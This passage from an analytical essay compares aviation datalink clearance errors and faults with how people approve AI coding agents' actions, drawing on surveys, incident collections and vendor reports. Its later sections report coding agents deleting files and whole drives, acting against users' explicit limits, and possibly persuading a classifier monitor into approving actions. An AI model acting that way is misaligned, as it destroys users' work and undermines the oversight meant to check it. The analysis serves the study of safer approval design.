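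Datalink has a preset answer to this question, WE CAN ACCEPT (level) AT (time). Cardosi and Lennertz think that several crews would have avoided the error if they had used it instead of free text or voice. The reports can't establish that, because a crew that has already mistaken the question for a clearance has little reason to look for the preset answer. Its free-text reply may result from the misunderstanding rather than cause it. One crew did use the preset answer, saying it could accept FL360 at 20:04. Two minutes later the controller cleared it to FL350, and the crew replied WILCO but flew to FL360.

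Someone who asks an AI agent "Can you delete the old backups?" might be asking whether it is able to or telling it to go ahead. A structured channel could require a separate approval before the agent deletes anything. That should help, but the datalink cases show that people can confuse a question with permission even when the two are different types of message.

Controllers use the word "expect" to help crews plan. One crew at FL380 had asked for FL410 and received a message about its speed that ended EXPECT NORMAL SPEED AT FL410. The crew climbed to FL410. The mandatory reports contain only this case by datalink and about five similar ones by voice. That doesn't show that datalink is safer, because nobody counted how often controllers told crews what to expect over each channel.

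ICAO's remedy is to send EXPECT HIGHER instead of EXPECT with a specific altitude. A crew that mistakes EXPECT HIGHER for a clearance still has no level to climb to, so it would probably have to ask. This seems more reliable than telling pilots to read carefully.

US departure clearances still combine EXPECT with an altitude. In May 2023, a business jet crew received a clearance that included "CLIMB VIA SID, EXPECT 13000 ft". A SID (standard instrument departure) is a published route out of an airport, often with altitude limits. Both pilots read EXPECT as EXCEPT and set 13,000 feet, although the limit was 5,000. The captain radioed that they were climbing to 13,000, and the controller did not object at first. The crew received an automatic warning about traffic above them before the controller asked about the altitude.

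A crew in 2019 had confused the same two words the other way round. Cardosi and Lennertz want controllers to use both words as little as possible in datalink clearances.

### The partial reroute message

The route message UM79 reads CLEARED TO (position) VIA (route clearance). Controllers use it to change part of a route. The named position is where the new part rejoins the old route, and the aircraft flies the new points before reaching it.

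Honeywell's *Future Air Navigation System (FANS) Datalink Update* gives the example of a new route to a point called BUKKO. The route includes at least one new point before BUKKO, so a crew that turns straight toward BUKKO deviates from its clearance. A controller who wanted the aircraft to fly straight there would send UM74, which begins PROCEED DIRECT TO.

Crews turn straight toward the named point partly because their displays may not show the whole clearance at first. On some Honeywell equipment, pilots must go to the last page and select another prompt to see the new points. Cardosi and Lennertz cite an ICAO warning that some displays leave out VIA ROUTE CLEARANCE until the crew loads the message. The named point is also familiar because it was on the old route. One pilot who received CLEARED TO AIR VIA ROUTE CLEARANCE, where AIR is the name of a point, "assumed it was via our original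 route clearance". The only new point appeared once, on the bottom line, and both pilots missed it.

UKFSC (2014), a British flight safety body, was already advising crews to make sure they understood the whole message, including "via", especially in older Boeing aircraft. Honeywell (2021) produced a video explaining what UM79 does and does not mean.

Loading UM79 before takeoff can delete the departure procedure the crew entered earlier. The crew then has to enter the procedure again, even if it has not changed. If they don't, they can fly the wrong route despite having read the message correctly.

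OPSGROUP describes a Boeing 777 crew that made both mistakes while taxiing at New York's JFK airport under pressure to get going. The crew thought the message cleared it direct to a point called YNKEE, and loading the route removed the departure procedure. The correct procedure appeared further down the message. Another pilot commented that loading a new route in their aircraft also removed the cruise altitude, takeoff speeds, departure runway and winds, which meant repeating most of the computer setup.

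The FAA's August 2023 safety alert, *Recommended Procedures for Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) and Partial Re-route*, reported 20 deviations in 2022 at Teterboro, New Jersey. The aircraft flew into the path of arrivals at nearby Newark, and controllers had to turn them quickly. The FAA concluded that the crews had probably not re-entered the departure procedure after receiving a UM79, a datalink message giving a partial reroute. It recommended that operators use standard procedures, including checklists, after every route change.

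Honeywell describes the alert as a warning about crews who mistake UM79 for a direct clearance. AIN's *Pilot Errors Prompt FAA Alert on CPDLC Procedures* mentions both that mistake and the missing departure procedure, but in the alert the FAA attributes the Teterboro deviations only to the missing procedure. The difference matters because clearer wording about the route would not stop the computer from deleting the procedure.

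The Teterboro messages already contained several reminders, including LOAD NEW ROUTE, the name of the departure procedure and the full route in readable text. Twenty deviations still occurred in a year. The reminders may have prevented many more, but the FAA does not say how many UM79 messages crews at Teterboro received.

Crews can also accept a route they have never seen. *CALLBACK 443* (2016), from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, describes a crew whose departure clearance appeared to match its flight plan. The pilots accepted it without pressing LOAD because they had already entered the route. After takeoff, a controller told them they were off course. They found a LOAD prompt on the third page of the message, pressed it, and saw a different route. A person approving an AI agent's action could make the same mistake by reading only a summary of the command.

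### Attempts to fix the wording

Some early messages marked a clearance as revised without showing the change. One crew taxiing at JFK received "THIS IS A REVISED CLEARANCE" with no route, and spent five to ten minutes looking down at the screens to work out what it meant.

The FAA's ground system later added the words LOAD NEW ROUTE because crews were not noticing that they had received a new route. The new wording confused a pilot whose crew missed a route change in September 2016. The pilot was used to seeing "revised clearance" whenever a route changed, so when the message contained "load new route" instead, the pilot assumed nothing had changed.

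The phrase, which designers had added to get crews to press a button, caused a different misunderstanding in July 2023. CHIRP reprinted a captain's account of a message that read "Load new route to LEV. Rest of route unchanged." Its free text listed another point, GLADZ, before LEV. The captain overlooked GLADZ because the route text was so short, and read the phrase as a clearance direct to LEV. The first officer did not notice either.

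One official thought the readable route text added to UM79 "seems to reduce errors", but Cardosi and Lennertz found that the FAA had collected no data on it. In late 2022, a software update removed CLEARED, CLEARED TO, VIA and AT from the added text, according to L3Harris' *Data Comm Operator Newsletter* (2024). Boeing 737s, the largest group of aircraft using datalink, were to get an update that would make the type of route change clearer on the screen.

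As of June 2024, L3Harris still reported several cases of crews flying the wrong route because they had not loaded a message, and some crews were still flying direct to the named point. The changes may have made the problem less common, but they had not eliminated it.

Readable text helps only if the crew finds it. In June 2023, a crew asked a tower controller why its clearance included "climb via SID" but no SID. The controller guessed what was on each of the crew's three pages and talked the pilots through them until they found the SID, which both had missed. The controller complained that controllers and crews see the same clearance in very different forms.

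L3Harris' *Pilot Handbook U.S. Domestic Controller/Pilot Datalink Communication (CPDLC) Operations* (2026) still requires crews to enter the departure procedure by hand, so they can forget to. A computer could catch the omission by comparing the route the aircraft is set to fly with the clearance, as North Atlantic controllers can do with CONFIRM ASSIGNED ROUTE. This check would also catch a misreading or a typing error without giving the crew more to read.

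In early 2026, the FAA warned operators that crews over the Atlantic were still loading datalink route messages late or incorrectly. AIN's *FAA InFO Warns of CPDLC Route Uplink Errors in North Atlantic Airspace* (2026) quotes Gander as describing "significant flight crew confusion". Gander also reported more radio congestion, which datalink is supposed to relieve.

### Replying without acting

A crew can understand a clearance, send WILCO and still not follow it. Guidance from OPSGROUP (2026) describes crews who accepted a route and then forgot to activate it, or found that they couldn't fly it. Some airlines therefore want crews to load, review and activate a route before they reply. Honeywell instead tells crews to reply first and activate the route once its status changes to ACCEPTED.

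A crew can reply to a clearance and then forget to carry it out, or carry it out and forget to reply, as the Midway crew did. L3Harris attributed about 25% of datalink issues in 2024 to crews not responding to certain messages. Forgetting to reply is probably the safer mistake, because the message stays open and the controller can notice and call. A WILCO closes the message, so the controller has no reason to check.

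This choice should matter less for AI agents, because the agent's software can run an action as soon as a person approves it. It would matter if the person had to carry out part of the action separately.

### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports can contain details that a message log would not, and these details can help identify a specific fix. For example, a log would not have shown that the two chimes at Midway sounded alike, or that the captain flying to LEV wanted to enter the route by hand to use a particular feature of the computer.

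Incident reports are a poor guide to how often an error happens. As of January 2022, the Data Communications Implementation Team considered flying direct after a UM79 the most common pilot error with datalink clearances in US en route airspace. Yet Cardosi and Lennertz count only four voluntary reports of it and say that none of the mandatory reports involved it. These counts are uncertain, because they list one voluntary report number twice and quote a mandatory report about the pilot who flew direct to AIR, but the error is rare in the reports either way.

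Many errors never lead to a reportable event, and controllers don't report every event that qualifies. The controller in the LEV case told the crew that he must have sent the message incorrectly, and cleared the aircraft direct to LEV. The captain thought the controller was being kind. If so, the captain's voluntary report may be the only record of the mistake.

Cardosi and Lennertz searched for voluntary reports in which an aircraft had left its assigned altitude or clearance, so crews who misread a message but caught the mistake in time would mostly be missing. The reports therefore can't show how often silent reading or another check succeeds.

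Reports could also increase simply because more flights use datalink. In October 2024, 41% of airline flights in US en route airspace used it, according to the FAA's *NAC Data Comm* (2024).

NASA says it does not have enough detail to judge the accuracy of the reports in its 2023 bulletin. Pilots can usually say what they thought a message meant, but they may be less reliable about why they misread it. In two of the four incidents, a pilot blames "expectation bias", a term that pilots may well have learned in training.

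Editing can introduce errors too. In the original report, the LEV captain admits failing to "use the LOAD prompt", but in the version that CHIRP reprinted from a 2024 NASA newsletter, the captain "used the LOAD prompt". The original makes more sense, because both versions say that the first officer programmed the direct route. A researcher with only the reprint might count this as a loading error.

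Sometimes the type of error is unclear. In 2019, a crew at FL410 asked for FL430, and both pilots saw a message that they took for a clearance to climb. As they passed 41,800 feet, they saw another message instructing them to return to FL410. Afterward, they could find neither message in the log. Cardosi and Lennertz list this case under wishful thinking, which could explain an imagined clearance to climb but probably not an imagined order to descend. The pilots may have misremembered the messages, or the log may have been incomplete.

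## Faults in the datalink and its software

Most of the errors in incident reports began when someone misread a message, forgot a step or sent confusing wording. Datalink can also fail when the controller sends the right clearance and the crew follows the one on its screen, because the two may differ.

### Clearances that arrive a day late

On September 12, 2017, a communications unit failed on an Alaska Airlines aircraft, and a climb clearance sent over the Iridium satellite network did not get through. After a reset on the aircraft's next flight, the old clearance appeared on the screen as a current instruction, and the new crew climbed 1,000 feet. *Iridium fault prompts ban by Oceanic ATC* (Selleck, 2017) also describes a Hawaiian Airlines aircraft that switched to another satellite network before a clearance reached it. The clearance arrived about 23 hours later, on the next flight, when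 Iridium became active again. That crew questioned it and did not climb.

The Iridium satellite network kept trying to deliver a message for up to 24 hours, according to the US business aviation association NBAA (2017). A climb clearance that arrives late may no longer be safe, because the other traffic may not be where the controller expected it to be. Fixed wording doesn't prevent this, since an outdated clearance can still be worded correctly. This can't happen with direct speech, because a radio call that nobody hears isn't delivered later.

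It is unclear whether the crews could see how old the messages were. NBAA wrote that pilots can see a time stamp on each message, while IFALPA's *Potential CPDLC Message Delivery Latency* (2017) warned that crews had no way of knowing when a message was sent. They may have been describing different cockpits. Even a visible time might not help much without a date, because a clearance almost 24 hours old would show a time within minutes of the current one.

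IFALPA suggested that crews query any level change they had not requested. This rule is useful, but it would not protect a crew that had just asked to climb and then received an old clearance to the level it wanted.

Several oceanic control centers, including Oakland, New York and Anchorage, banned datalink over Iridium until the company fixed the problem. Gander did not, because its software alerts controllers as soon as an aircraft deviates, according to Mumford's *Oceanic ATC's tell us their position on Iridium Satcom* (2017). Those alerts work whatever the cause of the deviation, but only after it has begun. Iridium started checking its queue every minute and discarding messages more than four minutes old. The centers had lifted their bans by early November, according to Mumford's *Iridium Fault Fixed* (2017).

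Other networks had this problem too. In 2019, the FAA found two faults that could delay messages in its new en route service, which then covered only the Kansas City and Indianapolis centers. Avionics International (2019) reported that affected airlines went back to voice for several weeks while the network companies fixed the faults.

### Timers for old messages

Many aircraft can check a message's age themselves. When an aircraft enters New Zealand's oceanic airspace, the ground system sends SET MAX UPLINK DELAY VALUE TO 300 SECONDS, and the crew enters that limit. According to Airways New Zealand's *Latency Monitor Implementation in NZZO FIR* (2022), Boeing's design shows the crew a late message with a warning, while Airbus's rejects it without showing it to the crew and tells the controller to resend it or call by voice. Europe's overland system has a fixed limit of 40 seconds, according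 to ICAO guidance reproduced by Albright, who writes a reference site for pilots.

| Where the check happens | Age limit | What happens to an older message |
|---|---|---|
| Iridium's queue | 4 minutes | The network discards it |
| Boeing aircraft over the ocean | 5 minutes | The crew sees it with a warning |
| Airbus aircraft over the ocean | 5 minutes | The aircraft rejects it and alerts the controller |
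| Aircraft using Europe's overland system | 40 seconds | Either of the last two, depending on the aircraft |

A crew that sees the warning must call the controller and must not act on the message until the controller clarifies it. Rejecting the message seems safer, because pilots sometimes overlook part of what is on the screen, but it can also block good messages. Airways New Zealand found two rejected messages that were only 14 and 16 seconds old. A software bug affected messages in transit when the hour changed.

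Late messages are uncommon but not negligible. Airbus aircraft in New Zealand's airspace rejected 1 in 1,152 messages as late, according to ICAO's *Latency Monitor* (2020). In the year to June 2022 they rejected about two a month, or roughly 1 in 1,500 of the year's 34,975 messages.

Some aircraft have no timer, or one that doesn't work properly. About 5% of the datalink traffic in New Zealand's airspace replied that it could not set the limit. North Atlantic crews must accept the instruction to set the limit even if they can't carry it out, so that the message doesn't stay open. ICAO wants them to add TIMER NOT AVAILABLE in free text. If they forget, the controller gets the same reply from an aircraft without a timer as from one that has set the limit.

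A timer also measures only network delay, and a clearance can become unsafe while the crew is reading it. SKYbrary's *CPDLC General Safety Considerations* gives the example of an aircraft at FL350 that has four minutes to descend 6,000 feet, to FL290, before it gets too close to crossing traffic. The controller tells it to descend at 2,000 feet per minute or more, which takes three minutes, plus one to start the descent. If the crew takes two minutes to respond, which is normally acceptable on datalink, and another to start the descent, only one minute is left, and the aircraft would need to descend at an impossible 6,000 feet per minute. No timer would flag this message, because it arrived promptly. SKYbrary advises sending it two minutes earlier or using voice.

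Approvals for AI agents can go stale in the same way. A user might return from lunch and approve a command that made sense when the agent proposed it, even though a colleague has changed the files since then. Having the software recheck the files just before running the command would be safer than relying on an expiry time alone.

### Disconnections in Europe

Europe's main problem was that aircraft kept losing their datalink connection. Avionics International's *Europe's Aircraft Data Link Service Network is Improving* (2018) defines a "provider abort" as a loss of service to one aircraft after more than six minutes without contact with the ground. The specification allowed one abort per 100 hours of datalink use, but a European study summarized by Avionics Today (2016) measured about 20.

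If aborts happen at random, a rate of 20 per 100 hours would interrupt about a third of flights that use datalink for two hours, compared with 2% at the permitted rate. By August 2018 the rate had fallen to 4.4 per 100 hours, which would interrupt about 8% of these flights.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, warned operators in *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications over Very High Frequency Data Link Mode* (2014) that resending failed messages could add to the congestion. It wanted crews to return to voice and reconnect only at the next planned opportunity, often the next flight.

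EASA's investigation attributed the faults to a combination of radio conditions and the use of one frequency for all traffic, and concluded that only a network with several frequencies would perform acceptably. The 2016 study found that equipment from different manufacturers varied in how well it kept a connection, because the standards left room for interpretation. The best equipment had fewer than four aborts per 100 hours, even without changes on the ground. According to SKYbrary, some control centers had already restricted datalink to aircraft on approved "white lists".

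The disconnections had delayed the deadline for equipping aircraft until 2020, and work on them continued well after that. A project from a 2023 EU funding round still aimed to eliminate known causes of aborts, according to the SESAR Deployment Manager, which coordinates Europe's air traffic upgrades. The network supplier SITA reported in *Summer 2025* that it had added another frequency across large parts of Europe.

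### Outages over the ocean

If the datalink disconnects over Europe, the crew can still speak to the controller, so the fault is only a nuisance. Over the ocean, the fallback is usually HF radio through an operator, which can't easily handle all the datalink traffic at once.

The FAA's *SITA Network Outage* describes a failure that began at 20:44 UTC on November 22, 2024. Datalink through SITA was completely down for about an hour at Oakland, New York and Anchorage, and delays at New York lasted until the next morning. The failure affected 234 flights at Oakland alone. Controllers there had to move aircraft farther apart, so they issued at least 13 altitude clearances that crews had not requested.

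The first notice from a network company came 40 minutes after the failure began, and SITA's own notice came after the complete outage had ended. *Oceanic Data Link Network Stability* (Jacobson, 2025) gives the standard for such notices as five minutes and reports that some networks serving Oakland and Anchorage exceeded their yearly limit of 520 minutes of unplanned outages.

A partial failure can be harder to recognize. During a four-day outage in November 2023, Oakland had outdated aircraft positions and could not directly contact several aircraft in nearly half of its airspace. The outage was delaying reports and messages before anyone identified it, according to *Addressing Performance and Reliability Issues for Communication Service Providers (CSPs)*, a paper by Canada, the United States and CANSO for ICAO's 2025 assembly.

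Sometimes messages get through in only one direction. A problem report published by the FAA describes a controller who sent a clearance to an Airbus A330 over the North Atlantic. The ground system received confirmation of delivery but no answer from the crew. The controller tried again six minutes later with the same result, then used voice. The network had lost the crew's replies, but to the controller it would have looked as if the pilots were ignoring the messages.

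### Clearances that nobody sent

Around 2010, an A330 crew over the ocean asked for FL360 and then reported seeing a clearance to climb to that level, but the ground system had not issued one. SKYbrary's *FANS CPDLC* warned that the aircraft might have received a message the controller never sent.

Airbus later examined the logs and found that no climb clearance had reached the aircraft. The controller had refused every request because of traffic, and there was no gap in the message numbers and no equipment reset. Airbus knew of no "ghost" messages in its system. The company was investigating its own product, but the ground system had no record of a clearance either.

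It is still unclear what the crew saw. Airbus first suggested that the pilots had misread their own request or opened an old clearance in the message record, which is on a different screen. It withdrew that explanation but gave airlines extra training material on how pilots can confuse the two screens, so an old clearance seems most likely. A log of received messages wouldn't show that a pilot had opened a clearance from an earlier flight.

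A similar fault had occurred the year before on another manufacturer's aircraft. In rare cases, a flight computer that had not been fully powered down after landing kept its messages and showed them on a later flight. As with Iridium, the crew would see a genuine clearance for a different flight, but a check in the network could not catch this fault because it was inside the aircraft.

Crews can also mistake a message from their own aircraft for one from the controller. When a request has gone unanswered for seven and a half minutes, some Airbus displays alternate between REMINDER and NO ATC REPLY. L3Harris warned in August 2026 that some pilots had taken this for approval and changed course or altitude. The reminder appears next to the request, where pilots expect the answer. They can tell it from a real clearance because a clearance comes with reply options such as WILCO and UNABLE.

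Software can also change a clearance after it arrives. Some flight computers choose the wrong point when several in their database have the same name. In an example from L3Harris, the clearance was PROCEED DIRECT IOW, and the computer loaded an IOW closer to the aircraft instead of the one on its route. The controller's message was correct, and the crew had used LOAD as instructed. The pilots could catch the error only by checking the loaded route on the map.

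### Messages the controller never sees

Some messages never reach the controller because the system is designed to block them. When the US domestic system rejects a pilot's free text, it rejects the whole message. If a crew adds a few typed words to a standard request for a higher level, the controller receives neither the words nor the request, and the crew sees MESSAGE NOT SUPPORTED BY THIS ATC UNIT.

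Over the ocean, crews can use the same equipment to send that request, including typed words. Cardosi and Lennertz expected crews to carry oceanic habits into domestic airspace and make mistakes as a result. In August 2026, L3Harris was still reminding pilots not to send free text, even as controllers were gaining the ability to send pilots free-text advisories.

The restriction has reasonable arguments in its favor. SKYbrary's *CPDLC Design and Implementation Safety Considerations* notes that free text gives people more options in unusual situations but makes misunderstandings more likely, for example through spelling mistakes. The crew can at least see from the error message that the request failed. An approval prompt for an AI agent would be worse if it let a user type "yes, but not the archive folder" and passed only the "yes" to the agent.

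In the domestic design that Cardosi and Lennertz described, the ground system could revise a route request to fit the aircraft's present position, so the controller saw an interpretation of the request instead of the original. The controller also had no indication, while one message from a pilot was waiting, that a second was behind it.

Cardosi and Lennertz note that printers can also corrupt text and lose pages, which is another reason for crews to act only on the cockpit display. Airbus recommended printing the message record after a flight with a misunderstanding, but that was to help investigators.

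### Authentication

Datalink messages generally have no cryptographic authentication, so an aircraft can't verify that a clearance came from a controller. It checks that the message appears to come from the connected control unit, but a capable attacker could imitate that unit. Voice isn't authenticated either, and anyone with a suitable radio can transmit on the frequency, but other pilots and the real controller may hear a false clearance and object.

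A more secure link is in development. *L-Band Digital Aeronautical Communications System (LDACS)*, from the internet standards body IETF, describes a ground-based system with built-in security, part of a wider move to internet protocols in aviation. The system would not reach aircraft far out over the ocean. Authentication alone would not have stopped the Alaska Airlines climb either, because a controller had sent that clearance. The aircraft would also have to check how old the message was and which flight it was for.

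### Failures of voice and the value of a log

A fair comparison must also include the failures of voice, such as stuck microphones and the long losses of contact in the Kansas City reports. Datalink can help with some of these. European controllers can send a message to every datalink aircraft on a frequency, asking crews to check that their microphones aren't blocking the frequency. A pilot who can't hear the controller may still be able to read the message.

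Datalink also makes faults easier to count. Control centers record voice too, but someone has to listen to the tapes, and Cardosi's en route study covered 47 hours. With datalink, Airways New Zealand could monitor a year of traffic, 106,738 messages, and classify each rejection by cause. Airbus could rule out a false message on the A330 by checking the logs. A tape of a misheard clearance could show what the controller said, but not whether the words had reached the cockpit clearly.

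## How people approve AI agents' actions in practice

A pilot answers a datalink clearance by choosing from a short list of replies, but an AI agent's user can give permission in at least five ways, sometimes within one session. Most of the evidence on how people do this comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

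### Five forms of approval

The simplest way to permit or limit an agent's actions is to type in the chat. Anthropic gives the examples "don't push", which tells Claude Code not to upload code to a shared copy, and "wait until I review before deploying". When Claude Code's automatic review is on, only a later message from the user lifts such a limit, so the agent can't decide for itself that the user has reviewed the work. Users can also permit an action that the software has blocked, but they have to be specific. For example, a force-push overwrites a project's shared history, and typing "you can force-push" has no effect because the user hasn't said which branch (line of development) it applies to. In effect, Anthropic has added required fields to the chat, though users have to know about them.

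The second form is a prompt that shows one command. Claude Code's Manual mode prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Codex has similar prompts, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one. A user had asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. One reply would approve the script and also stop Codex from prompting for that editing command again, so a user could create a standing rule while answering a question about one file.

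A user can also approve a whole plan. In plan mode, Claude Code studies the project and writes a plan before it edits any source files. The user can approve the plan and let the agent carry it out under automatic review, approve it but check each edit, or ask for more planning. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor, which a pilot can't do with a clearance. Shift+Tab normally switches between permission modes, but it approves the plan if the approval prompt is open. A user who presses it can commit to more than they intended, as a pilot can by pressing the cockpit button marked ACCEPT.

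In Claude Code, standing rules determine in advance whether the software allows an action, refuses it or asks the user for approval. Each rule names a tool and a pattern, such as any command that starts with "git push". According to Anthropic, the software first checks the refuse rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match.

In the newest form of approval, a second model reviews the agent's actions, and few of them reach a person. In Claude Code's version, called auto mode, reading files and editing the project mostly go ahead without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them. After a block, the agent gets the reason and usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

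Codex takes a different approach but reaches a similar result. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox and an approval policy. The sandbox typically confines the agent to its working folder and turns off network access, while the policy sets when the agent must stop and ask for approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a second agent can answer those requests instead of the user.

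OpenAI gives its reviewer the exact request and a shortened transcript, which typically includes messages from the agent. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. When Anthropic tried including them, along with the output of the agent's tools, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

Plan approval and the classifier mix structure with conversation, while the other three forms are mainly one or the other:

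| Form | Structured part | Conversational part |
|---|---|---|
| Permission in chat | None | The user's instructions and limits |
| Prompt for one command | The exact command and a list of replies | None, although the agent can write any command |
| Plan approval | A list of replies | The plan |
| Standing rules | The pattern and its result | None |
| Classifier | The proposed action and the decision to allow or block it | The user's messages, as evidence of what they want |

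A prompt to approve a command offers the user fixed replies, but the agent composes each command, so the text may be unfamiliar. Datalink messages are more structured because they mostly consist of standard phrases that pilots have seen before.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems on the market as of April 2026. It found approval prompts in 15, user-written rules in 14, and settings that limit what the agent can reach in 16. None used a model to check actions against the user's intent, but that finding is already out of date. OpenAI released Auto-review that April, and by late November Anthropic had made its classifier the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

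### Approval rates and approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. A later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives the figure as 97%. Anthropic suggests that many users are clicking by reflex, a habit known as approval fatigue.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because most commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. OpenAI's reviewer agent doesn't get tired, yet it approves about 99% of requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reviewer's work with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the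 refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

These numbers help explain why people stop reading the requests. With manual approval, someone would have had to answer all 720, and the reviewer judged only about one in 100 worth refusing.

Planting a dangerous command is a better test of attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the command in one ordinary approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

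The testers were not working on their own projects, so developers who are protecting their own files may do better. The decline could also partly reflect which testers reached the later prompts, since people who click quickly see more of them. Still, real users would have to catch nearly four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to catch even half. The result also supported a product change that Anthropic was announcing at the time, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful.

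In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result is harder to interpret because auto mode was not yet the default, and people who turned it on may have been doing different work from people who kept manual approval.

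Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but users also reject plans to ask for changes, so they may reject a plan they mostly like. The 39% rejection rate therefore doesn't show that users are good at spotting dangerous plans.

A plan is also only a description of what the agent will do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions. Reading the plan carefully offers little protection if the agent later departs from it.

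Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. As of June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands.

Many of these rules allow any command that runs Python or a similar language, which amounts to allowing almost anything, because a script can delete files or send them elsewhere. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI. One rule they found always let the agent start another copy of Codex with the checks turned off. Standing rules are the most structured form of approval, but they can also be among the broadest permissions users give. Auto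 mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on, because otherwise the classifier would never review the commands they allow.

### What developers say about their decisions

Usage figures can show what people clicked but not why. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. They asked 107 of those surveyed about permission, and respondents could agree with more than one statement.

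| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Are less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |

Developers gave some of the reasons in interviews. One was concerned about permissions at first but stopped caring because the requests were so similar. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time. A third often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline. Repetition and time pressure would affect how people respond to well-worded prompts too, although clearer prompts might be quicker to read.

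In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one kind. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

Developers who check code carefully don't necessarily check actions carefully. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance. Code and actions need separate checks because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their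 agents did.

Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve things without close review. Of this group, 70% often did so, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of any. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also see more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. One of Salerno's interviewees, however, said "horror stories" had made them more cautious. The survey can't show whether the awareness or the habit came first, but it gives little reason to think that warnings alone would make people read more carefully.

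Developers seem to watch more for misunderstandings than for danger. In Wu's survey, 65% said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This may help explain why users reject so many plans, since a plan shows the agent's direction better than a single command.

These answers describe what people think they do. In Salerno's survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, whereas 13.6% of Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command. The two groups were different, but people are also unlikely to remember approvals they gave without reading. Both surveys relied on volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Approving without close review isn't always a mistake, for example when the agent wants to rerun a familiar test. Neither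 study recorded actual decisions, so we can't tell from them how often careless approvals did damage.

### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report problems. Of the 290, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw without showing that it had caused damage. Some agents wiped entire drives, and 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved some permanent loss.

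Poor user review contributed to 105 of the reports, fewer than mistakes by the model (168) or weaknesses in the agent's software (218). In 80 of the 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. Six reports involved both.

The 80 cases of automatic approval provide little evidence about how to word a prompt, because the users were not reading prompts. Better prompts could have helped only by giving users less reason to turn them off. One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so it could clean up duplicate files, and Cursor later deleted 90% of the project.

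The 31 uninformative prompts are more relevant to design. In one, the agent asked for approval to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, and the prompt showed it exactly, but its effect depended on the code inside the file. A prompt can be accurate, short and fully structured and still leave out what the user needs to know. Zhong and colleagues would rather show users which files a command has changed, and let them undo the changes, than ask them to predict its effects.

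Like aviation incident reports, these reports don't include the total amount of use, so they can't show how often incidents happen. Twenty-eight percent of them involve automatic approval, and Anthropic says 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with the checks off. These similar figures don't establish that turning off the checks makes almost no difference, because they cover different products and periods, and people who report a loss don't always mention their settings. Users who refuse a dangerous command at a prompt also have little to report, so the collection can't show how much damage approval prompts prevented.

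### Permission and limits given in chat

In 56 of the 290 reports, the agent did not follow an explicit instruction. Zhong and colleagues found two mechanisms. In 38 reports, the model had the instruction but acted against it, and in 28, the instruction was no longer in the text the model was working from. Ten reports involved both.

An agent can lose an instruction because its model can work from only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. This text includes the conversation, the files the agent has read and the output of its commands. When a session nears the limit, the software replaces older material with a summary, which is called compaction. If the summary leaves out "wait until I review", the agent continues as if the user had never written it. A better summary might fix this, but a more obedient model would not. Anthropic warns users that instructions given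 only in conversation may be lost this way.

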